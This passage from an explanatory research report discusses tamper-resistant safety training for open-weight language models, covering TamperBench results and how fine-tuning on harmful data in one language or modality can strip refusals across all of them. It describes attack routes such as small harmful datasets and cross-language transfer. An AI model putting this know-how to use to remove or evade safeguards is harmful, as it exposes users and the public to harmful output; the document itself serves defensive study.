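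Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had already trained to resist tampering. The most resistant, trained with a method called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But its accuracy on the knowledge test was about 18% even before tampering, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven such methods to three models themselves, and none of the methods withstood the full range of attacks.

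Some methods helped against a weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. With a tuned version of a method called Booster, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Like freezing layers, such methods may protect against accidents but not against someone who chooses the training data.

*TamperBench* covers only text models, and there seems to be no published test of tamper-resistant training with requests made through speech or images. The benchmark's multilingual attack is the closest thing to a test outside English, but the main results score every tampered model on the same set of requests, so they don't show whether a defence holds better in some languages than in others.

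The transfer results suggest that a defence should be tested against harmful training data in other languages, in images and in speech, even if it withstands training on harmful English text. After each round of training, the model should be tested with harmful requests typed in English. Someone who wants to remove refusal can choose any language or modality for the training data, and if they all share the refusal step, training in the easiest one could remove refusal in the rest.

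Another option is to remove the model's ability to produce harmful content, as Orgad and colleagues partly did by pruning, so that safety depends less on refusal. For open-weight models, that ability must also stay low after someone retrains the pruned model on harmful data.

### Shared or separate safeguards

A shared refusal step lets developers improve safeguards in languages and modalities for which they have little safety data. Training shared neurons on English examples reduced harmful compliance in ten languages, and directions calculated from text made models refuse unsafe images more often. But a single failure can spread just as widely. In one study, 100 harmful examples in one language weakened refusal in all nine languages that Poppi and colleagues tested.

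Separate safeguards for each language, modality and harm category would keep a failure in one from affecting the others, but developers would have to train each safeguard, keep it working through later updates and test it on its own. Some would probably get little attention, and a separate safeguard for spoken Swahili could not benefit from the safety data in typed English.

Two of the audio models in Roh and colleagues' study roughly illustrate the choice. Audio Flamingo 3, which they think keeps speech more separate from text, was initially less likely than Qwen2.5-Omni to refuse harmful spoken requests, but training on transcripts did not remove its refusals. Training on either speech or transcripts weakened Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal of spoken requests.

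Giving each language or modality its own refusal mechanism would probably help more against accidents than against attacks. A company that fine-tunes on harmless Portuguese text might then damage only its model's Portuguese refusals. Someone removing refusals on purpose could repeat the process for each language or modality, and when a hundred examples are enough to remove one mechanism, ten mechanisms are only a modest obstacle. Safeguards that are separate from the model and outside the attacker's control are more useful against such a person. A developer who hosts a model can keep the shared refusal mechanism, which is easy to repair, and add a guard built from a different model. A developer who publishes the weights can recommend the same guard but can't make anyone use it.
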